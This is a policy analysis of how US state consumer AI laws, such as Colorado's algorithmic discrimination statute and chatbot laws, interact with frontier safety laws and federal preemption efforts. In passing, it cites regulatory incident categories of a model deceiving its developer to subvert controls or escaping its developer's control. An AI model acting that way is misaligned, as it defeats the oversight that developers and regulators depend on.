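# Whether State Consumer AI Laws Help or Hinder the Governance of Advanced AI Risk

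## The two kinds of state AI law and how one could affect the other

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence (AI), and state legislatures have written most of the rules specific to AI. In early 2026, 44 states had at least one such law, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's survey *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*. Consumer AI laws address harms that people already face, such as a hiring program that screens out applicants of one race or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. Frontier safety laws address catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models and bind the few companies that train them.

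State legislatures give most of their attention to consumer laws. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza et al., 2025) sorted 260 AI measures from the 2025 state sessions and listed seven major themes, including fake intimate images, election advertising, hiring and health care, but not catastrophic risk. These consumer laws could still affect the frontier laws that address catastrophic risk. A state that regulates chatbots may be training the officials who will later regulate frontier developers, but it may also be giving the AI industry its best argument for a federal law that overrides both kinds of state law.

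### What each kind of law does

California enacted both kinds of law in 2025. Its companion chatbot law requires operators to publish a safety protocol on their websites and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, as the law firm Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) explains. Its frontier safety law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. They must adopt a frontier framework, a published plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents to the state. One such incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what the model produces. Bad actors who obtain the weights can copy or weaponize the model, as Schmidt points out in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*.

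A chatbot operator is a deployer, meaning a company that uses an AI system or offers it to others, though statutes define the term differently. Many consumer laws also cover employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals that let software influence decisions about people. SB 53 applies to model developers, the companies that train a model or substantially change its weights.

The scale of harm differs just as much. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put before Congress in July 2026, covers the same ground as SB 53. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The model might help someone build a weapon, for instance, or escape its developer's control.

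People protected by a consumer law can usually complain. Many of these laws entitle them to notice that software took part in a decision, and some let them contest the result or ask for human review. The early signs of a catastrophe, however, mostly appear inside one company. For example, the FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, which no customer would see. Frontier laws therefore rely on incident reports, published plans and, in some versions, outside auditors. An office that is good at handling complaints is not necessarily good at evaluating a developer's risk assessment.

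The boundary between the two kinds of law is not always clear. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination (unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group caused by an automated system) put duties on developers as well as deployers. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, noted that those duties applied before anyone had used the system, whereas discrimination law ordinarily assigns liability afterwards. The Colorado law still counts as a consumer law here because it addresses present harm to individuals.

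### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even where state law conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into two types. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, a court infers from a statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. Courts usually infer this when the two laws conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. They also find implied preemption where federal regulation fills a whole field, as it does in nuclear safety.

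Both types of preemption have appeared in the AI dispute. The FRONTIER Act would expressly bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, invoked implied preemption in a draft policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

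Two features of preemption doctrine favour the states. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not intend to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it made that purpose clear, although the Congressional Research Service finds that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. Congress can also add savings clauses, which exempt whole categories of state law from preemption. The FRONTIER Act's clause exempts rules on deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and generally applicable laws (those not written specifically for AI, such as fraud and civil-rights statutes). Lawyers disagree about which laws count as generally applicable. A bill like this would preserve most state consumer AI laws but preempt state frontier AI laws.

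A federal floor lets states keep stricter rules, while a federal ceiling does not. Buzbee (2007) argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that the two have fundamentally different consequences for institutions. Under a floor, several lawmakers can keep responding to a risk. Buzbee (2009) observed that ceilings have been far less common. A third option, a moratorium, bans states from enforcing AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules in their place. Without such rules, a moratorium runs into a constitutional problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins read Supreme Court precedent to mean that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there.

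An executive order is weaker than any of these because it is an instruction from the President to the executive branch, not a law enacted by Congress. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, wrote that the December 2025 order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only where Congress has given the agency that power. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) distinguishes orders that rest on an express grant of authority in a statute, which have a stronger legal basis. Other orders work by putting pressure on states, either by having government lawyers sue them or by threatening their grants. Bullock thought the threat to grants had the most potential to change what states do.

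### How consumer laws could help

An attorney general's office that enforces a chatbot law hires investigators and learns what records to demand from an AI company and how to recognize evasive answers. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) expected state attorneys general to become increasingly important while federal oversight was absent. Their skill would still be useful under a federal regime, since the FRONTIER Act would let them opt in to receive developers' incident reports and to enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Consumer laws can build this capacity only if they are enforced, so the evidence for it would be cases brought under them, with staff and budgets, and the same offices or people later working on frontier enforcement.

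Consumer laws could also supply requirements for later statutes to reuse, such as risk assessments, outside audits or the duty to publish a policy and follow it. Evidence of this would include shared wording, drafters who say they borrowed from a consumer law, and court rulings on a requirement in a consumer case that later protect it in a frontier one. Resemblance alone is weak evidence because both laws could have drawn on another source. Bullock describes SB 53 as requiring safety protocols of a kind that every frontier developer already writes and publishes, so the legislature may have borrowed the idea from industry.

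Consumer AI issues may also bring in allies, because legislators who care about children's safety, privacy and fake images may defend state authority in general, even if they have never thought about runaway AI. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that in June 2026 more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to strip preemption from an earlier Obernolte-Trahan draft. Goodwin reads that draft as leaving much existing state law intact, so the letter is some evidence that such legislators will defend more than their own statutes. The evidence is not strong, because some state lawmakers clearly feared for consumer protections too. A better test is whether these legislators still oppose preemption once a savings clause protects their own laws.

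### How consumer laws could hinder

Consumer AI bills could make frontier bills harder to pass by using up time and political capital. Legislative sessions are short, and a governor will confront the technology industry only so many times. A sponsor who spends two years on a hiring software bill has less time and goodwill left for a frontier bill. If this effect is real, frontier bills should stall or be narrowed in sessions where consumer bills take up the effort, and people involved in the negotiations should give that as the reason. California enacted both kinds of law in a single year, which is evidence against the strict claim that one always crowds out the other, though its legislature has more staff and time than most.

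The patchwork argument holds that differing state AI laws burden companies enough to justify one federal rule. In weighing a federal ban, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wrote that preemption would in principle spare startups high compliance costs and give businesses consistent rules. In November 2025, President Trump demanded one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Each state consumer AI law adds to the patchwork. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has been most likely to preempt state laws after conflicting ones had begun to multiply but before they became entrenched. In September 2025, they judged that AI had not reached that point.

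If consumer laws strengthen this argument for preemption and thereby endanger frontier laws, we should see advocates of preemption citing consumer laws by name, and federal texts that cover frontier laws as a result. Supporters of preemption have pointed to Colorado's law. But according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, they have also pointed to SB 1047, a California frontier safety bill that never took effect, so consumer laws are at most part of their complaint.

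Finally, consumer laws might divide the people who want AI regulated. Civil-rights and consumer groups want one set of protections and AI safety groups want another, so a negotiator in Congress can offer to save one set by giving up the other. Signs of a division would be the two camps taking opposite positions on the same bill, or one camp accepting a deal that sacrifices the other's laws. The June 2026 draft did not split them cleanly, because it drew criticism from both sides for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away child safety and civil-rights law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did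 too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### Why the effect is hard to test

Nobody can observe what California would have done without its chatbot law, and comparing states that have many consumer AI laws with states that have few provides little evidence of whether those laws help or hinder frontier safety laws. The three states with frontier safety laws, California, New York and Illinois, are large, have Democratic legislatures and readily regulate business in other areas. Those traits could have produced both kinds of law without either helping the other.

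The same problem arises at the federal level, where opponents of state regulation might have sought preemption even without state consumer AI laws. Just Security's *Beware AI Preemption Trap* describes an industry that first argued that existing law already covered AI's risks, then turned to preemption when state legislatures disagreed. On that account, any AI-specific statute would have provoked the same response. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the White House has also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, which suggests that it objects to state AI lawmaking in general. And the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz directed its constitutional argument at New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law.

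Timing gives some support to the other view. The moratorium that a House committee approved in May 2025 covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, and the statutes the moratorium would have suspended were consumer laws, although its backers could see that frontier bills were coming.

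The most useful evidence is probably Bullock's comparison of the leaked draft of the December 2025 executive order with the signed version. The draft criticized both Colorado's law and SB 53, and it dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. The signed order still criticized Colorado's law but no longer mentioned SB 53 or catastrophic risk. So the White House opposed frontier laws for their own sake, which weakens the claim that consumer laws provoked the attack on state AI laws. Yet it chose the consumer law as its public justification. Colorado's law could even have diverted attention from California's, though Bullock still thought SB 53 was a probable target.

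The remaining evidence is weaker and consists of the order of events, successive drafts of the same text, enforcement records, and the reasons participants gave. Those reasons need the most care, because a lobbyist who dislikes a frontier AI law has a strong incentive to complain instead about hiring laws that differ from state to state.

### Timeline, May 2024 to December 2026

- 17 May 2024: Governor Jared Polis signs Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law.
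- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first major frontier safety bill.
- 24 March 2025: Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoes a Virginia bill similar to Colorado's law.
- 13 May 2025: The House Energy and Commerce Committee approves a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws; the full House passes a version that month, as Bullock (2025) notes.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate strikes the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, which Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls a clear rejection.
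- August 2025: Colorado's legislature delays its law to 30 June 2026.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 2 December 2025: A bid to put preemption into the annual defense bill falters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act.
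- 9 January 2026: The Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a national standard that overrides state laws.
- 14 May 2026: Polis signs a narrower replacement for Colorado's law.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act, with three years of preemption.
- 1 July 2026: The FTC votes 2 to 0 to seek comment on its preemption statement.
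- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, which adds independent audits of frontier developers.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the House.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand.
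- Early December 2026: Congress has passed no statute preempting state AI laws, and the new House takes over in January.

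## The count of a thousand state AI bills

Advocates of preemption have usually backed the patchwork argument with a count of the AI bills introduced in state legislatures, which they put at "1,000+" for 2025. Adler's *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025) described the figure as central to the fight in Congress over a moratorium. A week after the Senate struck the moratorium, Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) still called the bills it would have stopped a "legislative tsunami". In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025) that December, the White House AI czar David Sacks complained of "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" and said this would be hard on startups. By March 2026 Sacks was citing 1,200 bills, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a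 memo for the Institute for Family Studies.

The count of a thousand state AI bills includes both consumer and frontier bills. If nearly all of those that would regulate anyone are consumer bills, then the main statistic in a campaign that also threatens frontier laws comes from consumer lawmaking.

### Who counted the bills

Several organizations counted more than 1,000 state AI bills. MultiState, which tracks legislation for clients, listed 1,136 by November 2025. The Vanderbilt AI Law Lab, using state legislative records, counted 1,065 active bills by August. Researchers at the University of Florida reported more than 1,000, using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures.

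MultiState defines AI bills broadly. The list in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* includes study committees, budget items that encourage AI investment, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and "right to compute" bills. Montana's right-to-compute law restricts the government's ability to limit people's use of computing power, so the total includes bills that shield AI from regulation as well as bills that regulate it. On average, fewer than 15% of introduced bills become law, according to the same page.

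Sacks's 1,200 is harder to trace. Hayden understood Sacks to mean bills introduced in 2026, but the number is close to MultiState's final 2025 total of 1,208. In the month Sacks cited the figure, the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted a little over 800 bills for the 2026 session. Sacks may have been quoting the previous year's number.

### From 1,136 bills to 26 laws

By November 2025, states had enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced, or 12%. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorted those laws by what they required and of whom. It found that 65 addressed deepfakes, usually by punishing the person who makes or spreads one. Another 19 put duties only on public bodies, such as a California law that makes police disclose when AI helped write a report. A further 26 contained no mandate and did things like set up a task force. The remaining 26, or 2.3% of the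 bills introduced, put specific mandates on private developers or deployers.

Most of those 26 are narrow. Fifteen apply to deployers in one industry or profession. For example, Nevada bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut service in an emergency, and California requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human. Only one of the 26, California's SB 53, is a frontier safety law.

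New York's RAISE Act came too late to be included in that count. The year-end update of MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* raised the totals to 1,208 bills and 144 laws. Of those laws, 28 impose mandates on the private sector, including two frontier safety laws. The share of introduced bills that became laws with such mandates was still 2.3%.

That percentage is slightly too low. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counted such pairs twice among the introduced bills but once among the enacted ones. Bills in many states could still pass in 2026. A few of the deepfake laws also do bind companies. Texas, for example, requires apps and websites to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. But no plausible correction would raise the count from 28 laws to hundreds.

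### What the recounts found

Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills while Congress was still considering the moratorium. About 40% did not seem to be about AI. Of the rest, about 90% put no specific requirements on AI developers, and some of those helped the industry. For 1,000 bills, that would leave 600 about AI, 60 of them with specific requirements for developers. Adler would have been surprised if more than 40 or so bills a year mattered for frontier development, and expected the vast majority of those to fail. MultiState's results are roughly similar. Of the 136 enacted laws it counted, ten, or 7%, fell into its two groups of developer mandates.

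The figure of 40 is an upper guess, and it covers more than frontier safety bills. For example, a bill that makes developers disclose their training data matters to a frontier company even if its purpose is to protect publishers.

In the most systematic recount, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union searched state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 for terms such as "automated decision systems" and "large language model". They excluded bills that mentioned AI only in passing, as well as budget bills, which cover too many subjects. That left 1,804 bills, 1,564 of them from the states. The researchers then used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, to sort the bills into 12 topics, which they combined into seven clusters.

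Among state bills, 497 dealt with synthetic content and generative AI, 409 with task forces and 288 with consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. A bill could belong to more than one cluster. None of the seven clusters was about catastrophic risk, but some of the bills may have been. The consumer cluster includes a Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems, and a program that groups bills by vocabulary would probably put a frontier AI bill there too, because of its language on audits and risk assessments.

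The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) divided the 2025 bills by theme. The largest theme was government use and oversight of AI, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection (113), transparency and labelling (91), child safety (72), and biometrics and deepfakes (64). Frontier safety was not among the five largest themes. The dataset is preliminary, and its consumer protection theme is narrower than consumer AI law as a whole because it covers only bills built on existing law against unfair and deceptive practices.

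The Consumer Federation of America published its recount, *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), just before a September 2025 House hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" It used Vanderbilt's database and found that states had signed 219 of the 1,065 bills into law. About 62% of those laws came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024, which undercuts the claim that a few Democratic states were writing the country's AI rules. The paper also cited a much narrower list from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which had only 56 bills, six of them enacted. Its weakest point is that AI bills made up 0.4% of all state legislation, because the quarter of a million bills on other subjects do not reduce a company's costs.

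Hayden covered only enacted laws, from 2023 to 2025. Of 276 laws related to AI, 33 (12%) specifically regulated developers or deployers, and these came from 12 states. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) reported a similar number for the same years, with 27 laws in 14 states that directly or indirectly affect private developers and deployers. The two counts support each other on the approximate number of such laws, though they are not fully independent because Hayden took a few bills from an earlier Future of Privacy Forum report.

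### Why the totals disagree

Two other counts for 2025 widen the range. The Transparency Coalition (2025) tracked nearly 600 bills and 73 laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives 159 AI laws for 2025, a figure from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts data center laws separately.

| Count for 2025 | As of | Bills | Laws | What it includes |
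|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | August | 1,065 | 219 | Any AI legislation active that year |
| MultiState | November | 1,136 | 136 | A broad list of AI subjects |
| MultiState | Year end | 1,208 | 144 | The same list |
| Babwah Brennen | Year end | Not given | 159 | AI laws, without 37 on data centers |
| Transparency Coalition | Late October | Nearly 600 | 73 | AI-related bills in 45 states |
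| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | July | 56 | 6 | General rules for private organizations |

Vanderbilt counted 219 laws and MultiState counted 136. The difference must come mainly from what each organization considers an AI law, since Vanderbilt's larger count is three months older and timing therefore can't explain it. Vanderbilt had fewer bills than MultiState but more laws, so its additional laws were probably of a kind that passes easily. State budgets are a likely example, because a legislature has to pass one and a single line about AI can put the whole budget on a list of AI laws. Hayden's 276 laws include 43 with AI-related spending.

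Narrow lists leave out too much. The IAPP omits laws that apply to a single sector, and it acknowledges in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* that this excludes many bills in busy areas such as chatbots, health and pricing. A health insurer reading that list would miss most of the AI rules that apply to insurers.

The 2026 counts differ even more. On 20 March, Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported the National Conference of State Legislatures' figure of more than 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C. Another count that month reached 1,561. Bills left over from the previous year may explain part of the gap. MultiState notes that 23 states let unfinished 2025 bills continue into 2026, and an organization can count these again or leave them out. Counts of chatbot bills also differ. The Free State Foundation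 found 22 in the national database, while Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 100 for the year. Some of those came later, but one database may also file a bill under child safety or health when another files it under chatbots.

### Ball's case that the patchwork became real

The recounts show that the number was a poor measure of regulation in 2025, but they don't refute the worry behind it. Dean Ball, who had worked on technology policy in the Trump administration and had dismissed the number, gave the most careful version of that worry in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026). Ball repeated an earlier judgment that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless, but thought this had changed two weeks into January 2026. By then, Ball argued, there were too many substantive bills for one person to follow, and they took different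 approaches to the same subjects.

Ball described three ways state law tends to develop. States may converge on nearly identical statutes. They may settle on a handful of frameworks, with the strictest generally becoming the national standard, as happened with data privacy. Or they may produce a patchwork of rules that do not group neatly. Ball thought the early signs pointed to a patchwork.

The evidence was mostly examples. On transparency, a New York bill would have required every generative AI developer to publish the web address of each source in its training data, and another would have required health insurers to submit the training data of the models they use. A Missouri bill would have required anyone sharing an image, video or audio file made or modified with AI to label it. On child safety, Florida legislators proposed hourly reminders that a chatbot is not human, and a Tennessee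 bill would have made it a felony to train a model that can form an emotional relationship with a user.

One such strict law could matter more than hundreds of bills about task forces. A company can show a pop-up only in Florida, but it trains a model once and offers it everywhere. If Tennessee could enforce its bill against developers elsewhere, they would have to change the model for the whole country or keep it out of Tennessee. Ball thought the bill was probably unconstitutional, but the same reasoning applies to any state rule about how companies train models. Ball also believed many pending bills would have effects outside their own states. Winters and Weiland reply that most bills fail, but only one of this kind has to pass to affect models nationwide.

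If the strictest state sets the standard for everybody, companies face one demanding set of rules, written by legislators most Americans did not elect. That is a reason to object to California's influence, but a single set of rules does not match Sacks's complaint about fifty states going in fifty directions.

The rest of the 2026 session partly supported Ball's view. Babwah Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, but the laws regulated more consumer products. Fourteen states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products, up from two in 2025, and states passed at least six new laws on health insurers' use of AI. Most of the chatbot laws built on the earlier California and New York statutes, with warnings that the chatbot is not human and rules about self-harm and sexual content involving minors. They differed on age verification and parental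 supervision, where Republican-backed bills tended to be stricter. This looks more like Ball's second pattern, a few related frameworks, than a patchwork. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Ball had called "awful", nearly disappeared.

Hayden went further, seeing an emerging consensus in the laws enacted through 2025 because states kept returning to the same concerns, such as transparency and the safety of children. But two states can share a concern and still impose different duties, and Hayden acknowledged that the laws do not all use the same definitions. Pham and colleagues found little copying from three well-known model bills, written by a civil-rights group, the software company Workday and the American Legislative Exchange Council. Only a handful of bills a year shared ten or more closely matching sentences with any of them. The test would not detect states copying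 each other's enacted laws, as they did with chatbots.

### Compliance costs and contradictions

Critics of the patchwork say it is expensive far more often than they measure the expense. Jones (2026) wrote the most recent industry statement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, for a technology trade association. Jones warns that inconsistent definitions and duties "can increase compliance costs" but gives no figure. The Free State Foundation notes that a company could "theoretically" face 51 different laws on one activity, but gives no example of an activity with close to that many.

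*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, makes the most plausible version of the claim. It argues that the problem for a startup is inconsistency across states rather than any one rule. Hayden notes that bills define a "high risk" AI system differently, so a company may need a lawyer to check each state's definition even where the duties turn out to be the same. That expense does not shrink with the size of the company, so it would burden a startup more than Google. To measure the cost of the patchwork, someone would have to take what a company spends on meeting all the states' rules and subtract what it would spend on meeting the strictest state's rules alone. The amount subtracted is the cost of regulation, which a federal law could impose just as well.

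The evidence on contradictions is better, because anyone can compare the laws. Adler asked critics to cite state AI laws that contradict each other, instead of implying contradictions with a bill count. Two states' laws contradict each other in the strict sense if a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. Ball, Jones and the Free State Foundation do not identify such a pair.

Chatbot rules differ mostly in degree. California's law requires a reminder to minors every three hours, and the Florida bill would have required one every hour for all users, so an hourly reminder would satisfy both. Likewise, some states require age checks and others do not. A company can comply by following the stricter rule everywhere, though it may annoy users in states that don't require it.

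The laws on AI therapy come closer to conflicting. Illinois requires a licensed professional to provide therapy, including over the internet, and forbids AI from making independent therapeutic decisions. Utah allows mental health chatbots if the company discloses that they are not human and protects users' data. A company could lawfully offer a therapy chatbot in Utah but have to block it in Illinois. It could obey both laws, but not by offering the same product nationwide.

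Most of what states enacted in 2025 was probably easier to comply with than this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) examined 210 bills that could affect private companies. The most common safeguard in the bills that passed was telling people they were dealing with an AI system, and legislators moved away from heavier requirements such as impact assessments. Ball's warning that "transparency" can conceal serious burdens is fair for the New York training-data bills, but much less so for a notice on a chatbot.

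### How much of the count is consumer law

None of the recounts sorted bills into consumer and frontier law, but together they suggest that frontier safety bills made up roughly 0.5% to 3.5% of the headline total. The high figure comes from dividing Adler's 40 bills by MultiState's 1,136. The low figure uses the Future of Privacy Forum's count, in which only 2.9% of industry-facing bills, or about six, were about frontier or foundation models. Adding everything the Forum labelled AI safety raises that share to about 8%, or 17 bills.

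The share of bills that concern consumers depends on whether deepfakes count. In the Brown and ACLU data, 18% of state bills imposed consumer protection requirements on AI systems and 32% concerned synthetic content, with some overlap. The University of Florida's four consumer themes, which include deepfakes, add up to 340 bills, or about a third of the total. A reasonable range is from a fifth of the bills, if only rules for companies count, to nearly half, if deepfakes do too. Most of the rest concerned task forces, schools, budgets and government's own use of AI.

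Even on the assumptions that give frontier bills their largest share, consumer bills outnumbered them by about five to one. The imbalance is greater among laws that bind companies. Of the 28 from 2025, 26 were not frontier laws, and nearly all of those 26 protected consumers, patients or children. In 2026 only Illinois added a full frontier safety law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' frontier laws as built on the same elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they also add little variety to the rules.

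The count therefore supports the view that consumer laws hinder frontier governance, at least by supplying material for the patchwork argument. Almost all the examples in Ball's essay are consumer bills, and Ball concludes from their number and variety that preemption must be expansive, because Congress cannot displace such laws one at a time. The broader a preemption statute is, the more likely it is to displace frontier laws too.

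The administration also named specific state laws it considered dangerous, and Hayden reports that its examples included both Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and New York's RAISE Act. Without any consumer bills, Sacks could not have cited the figure of 1,200, but the White House could still have attacked the RAISE Act, which is a frontier law.

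## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law

Advocates of preemption cited counts of state AI bills and used Colorado as their example. SB 24-205, the state's 2024 statute on algorithmic discrimination, is the strongest case of a consumer law damaging state authority over AI. Governor Jared Polis criticized it the day he signed it and later supported a moratorium that would have covered every state's AI laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order singled it out. SB 24-205 was also the first state AI law the Justice Department challenged in court, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect.

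All of that hurt the Colorado law, but it hurt frontier safety laws only if the objections also applied to them, and many were specific to discrimination.

### What SB 24-205 required

The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning systems that make a consequential decision about a person or are a substantial factor in one. These include decisions about hiring, lending, housing, insurance, health care and education. Developers and deployers both owed a duty of care, which required them to take reasonable steps to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to adopt a risk management policy and complete an impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The assessment had to describe the system's intended use, data, known limitations and risk of discrimination.

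The definition of discrimination had an exception for companies that used AI to widen their pool of applicants or customers in order "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exception was a small part of the statute, but it became one of the two targets of the federal government's case.

### Polis and the case for preemption

Governor Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May 2024 with a statement that expressed "reservations" and warned that "a patchwork across the country" could hamper innovation. He used the patchwork argument against a consumer law a year before the House committee acted on it by approving the moratorium.

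Other Colorado officials soon called for changes too. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) filed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, collects their statements. In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise the law. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. Polis called a special session that August, but legislators could not agree on amendments and only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

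Polis also supported the ten-year federal moratorium, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The moratorium would have stopped Colorado from enforcing SB 24-205 and California from enforcing a frontier safety law. The most direct way a consumer law could endanger frontier laws is for a governor who regrets it to support a federal ban on all state AI laws.

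The trouble with SB 24-205 may not have led Colorado officials to support a moratorium on state AI laws. Polis objected to state-by-state regulation in his signing statement, before the law had caused any trouble, so he might have backed a moratorium anyway. Weiser called the law "really problematic" in August 2025 but was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium, so an official could dislike Colorado's law and still defend the right of states to pass others. Polis's support also had little effect, since the Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously.

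### From xAI's lawsuit to the replacement law

The criticism from Colorado's own leaders was more useful to the law's opponents in court. On 9 April 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law. Weiser now had to defend a statute he had publicly asked the legislature to fix. The suit approvingly quotes Polis and five other top Colorado Democrats, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*.

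The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) called this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. Weiser did not oppose the department's request to join. The judge had little choice but to allow it, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once the U.S. Attorney General certifies that it is of general public importance.

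Three days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement at both sides' request, without considering whether the law was constitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) says that a federal court "blocked" the law, which is easy to misread as a ruling against it. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. xAI must file its request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

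Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It removed the duty of care, the risk management policies, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Deployers must instead tell people when they use software to materially influence a consequential decision. Someone who receives an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review the decision. Existing discrimination law applies to these decisions, and courts are to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

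The lawsuit may have added urgency to the rewrite, but it did not cause it. Colorado's governor, Polis, and much of the state's technology industry had wanted a weaker law for two years. Polis convened a working group in autumn 2025, before the executive order, and in March 2026 released a proposal to drop bias audits and detailed mitigation plans. xAI sued a month later.

The rewrite also removed the parts of the law most likely to help frontier governance. In an impact assessment, as in a frontier framework, a company describes its own risks and precautions, and the duty to tell the attorney general about discrimination resembles incident reporting. Colorado's staff could have learned to judge such documents. Under SB 26-189 they will spend more time checking whether companies sent the right notices.

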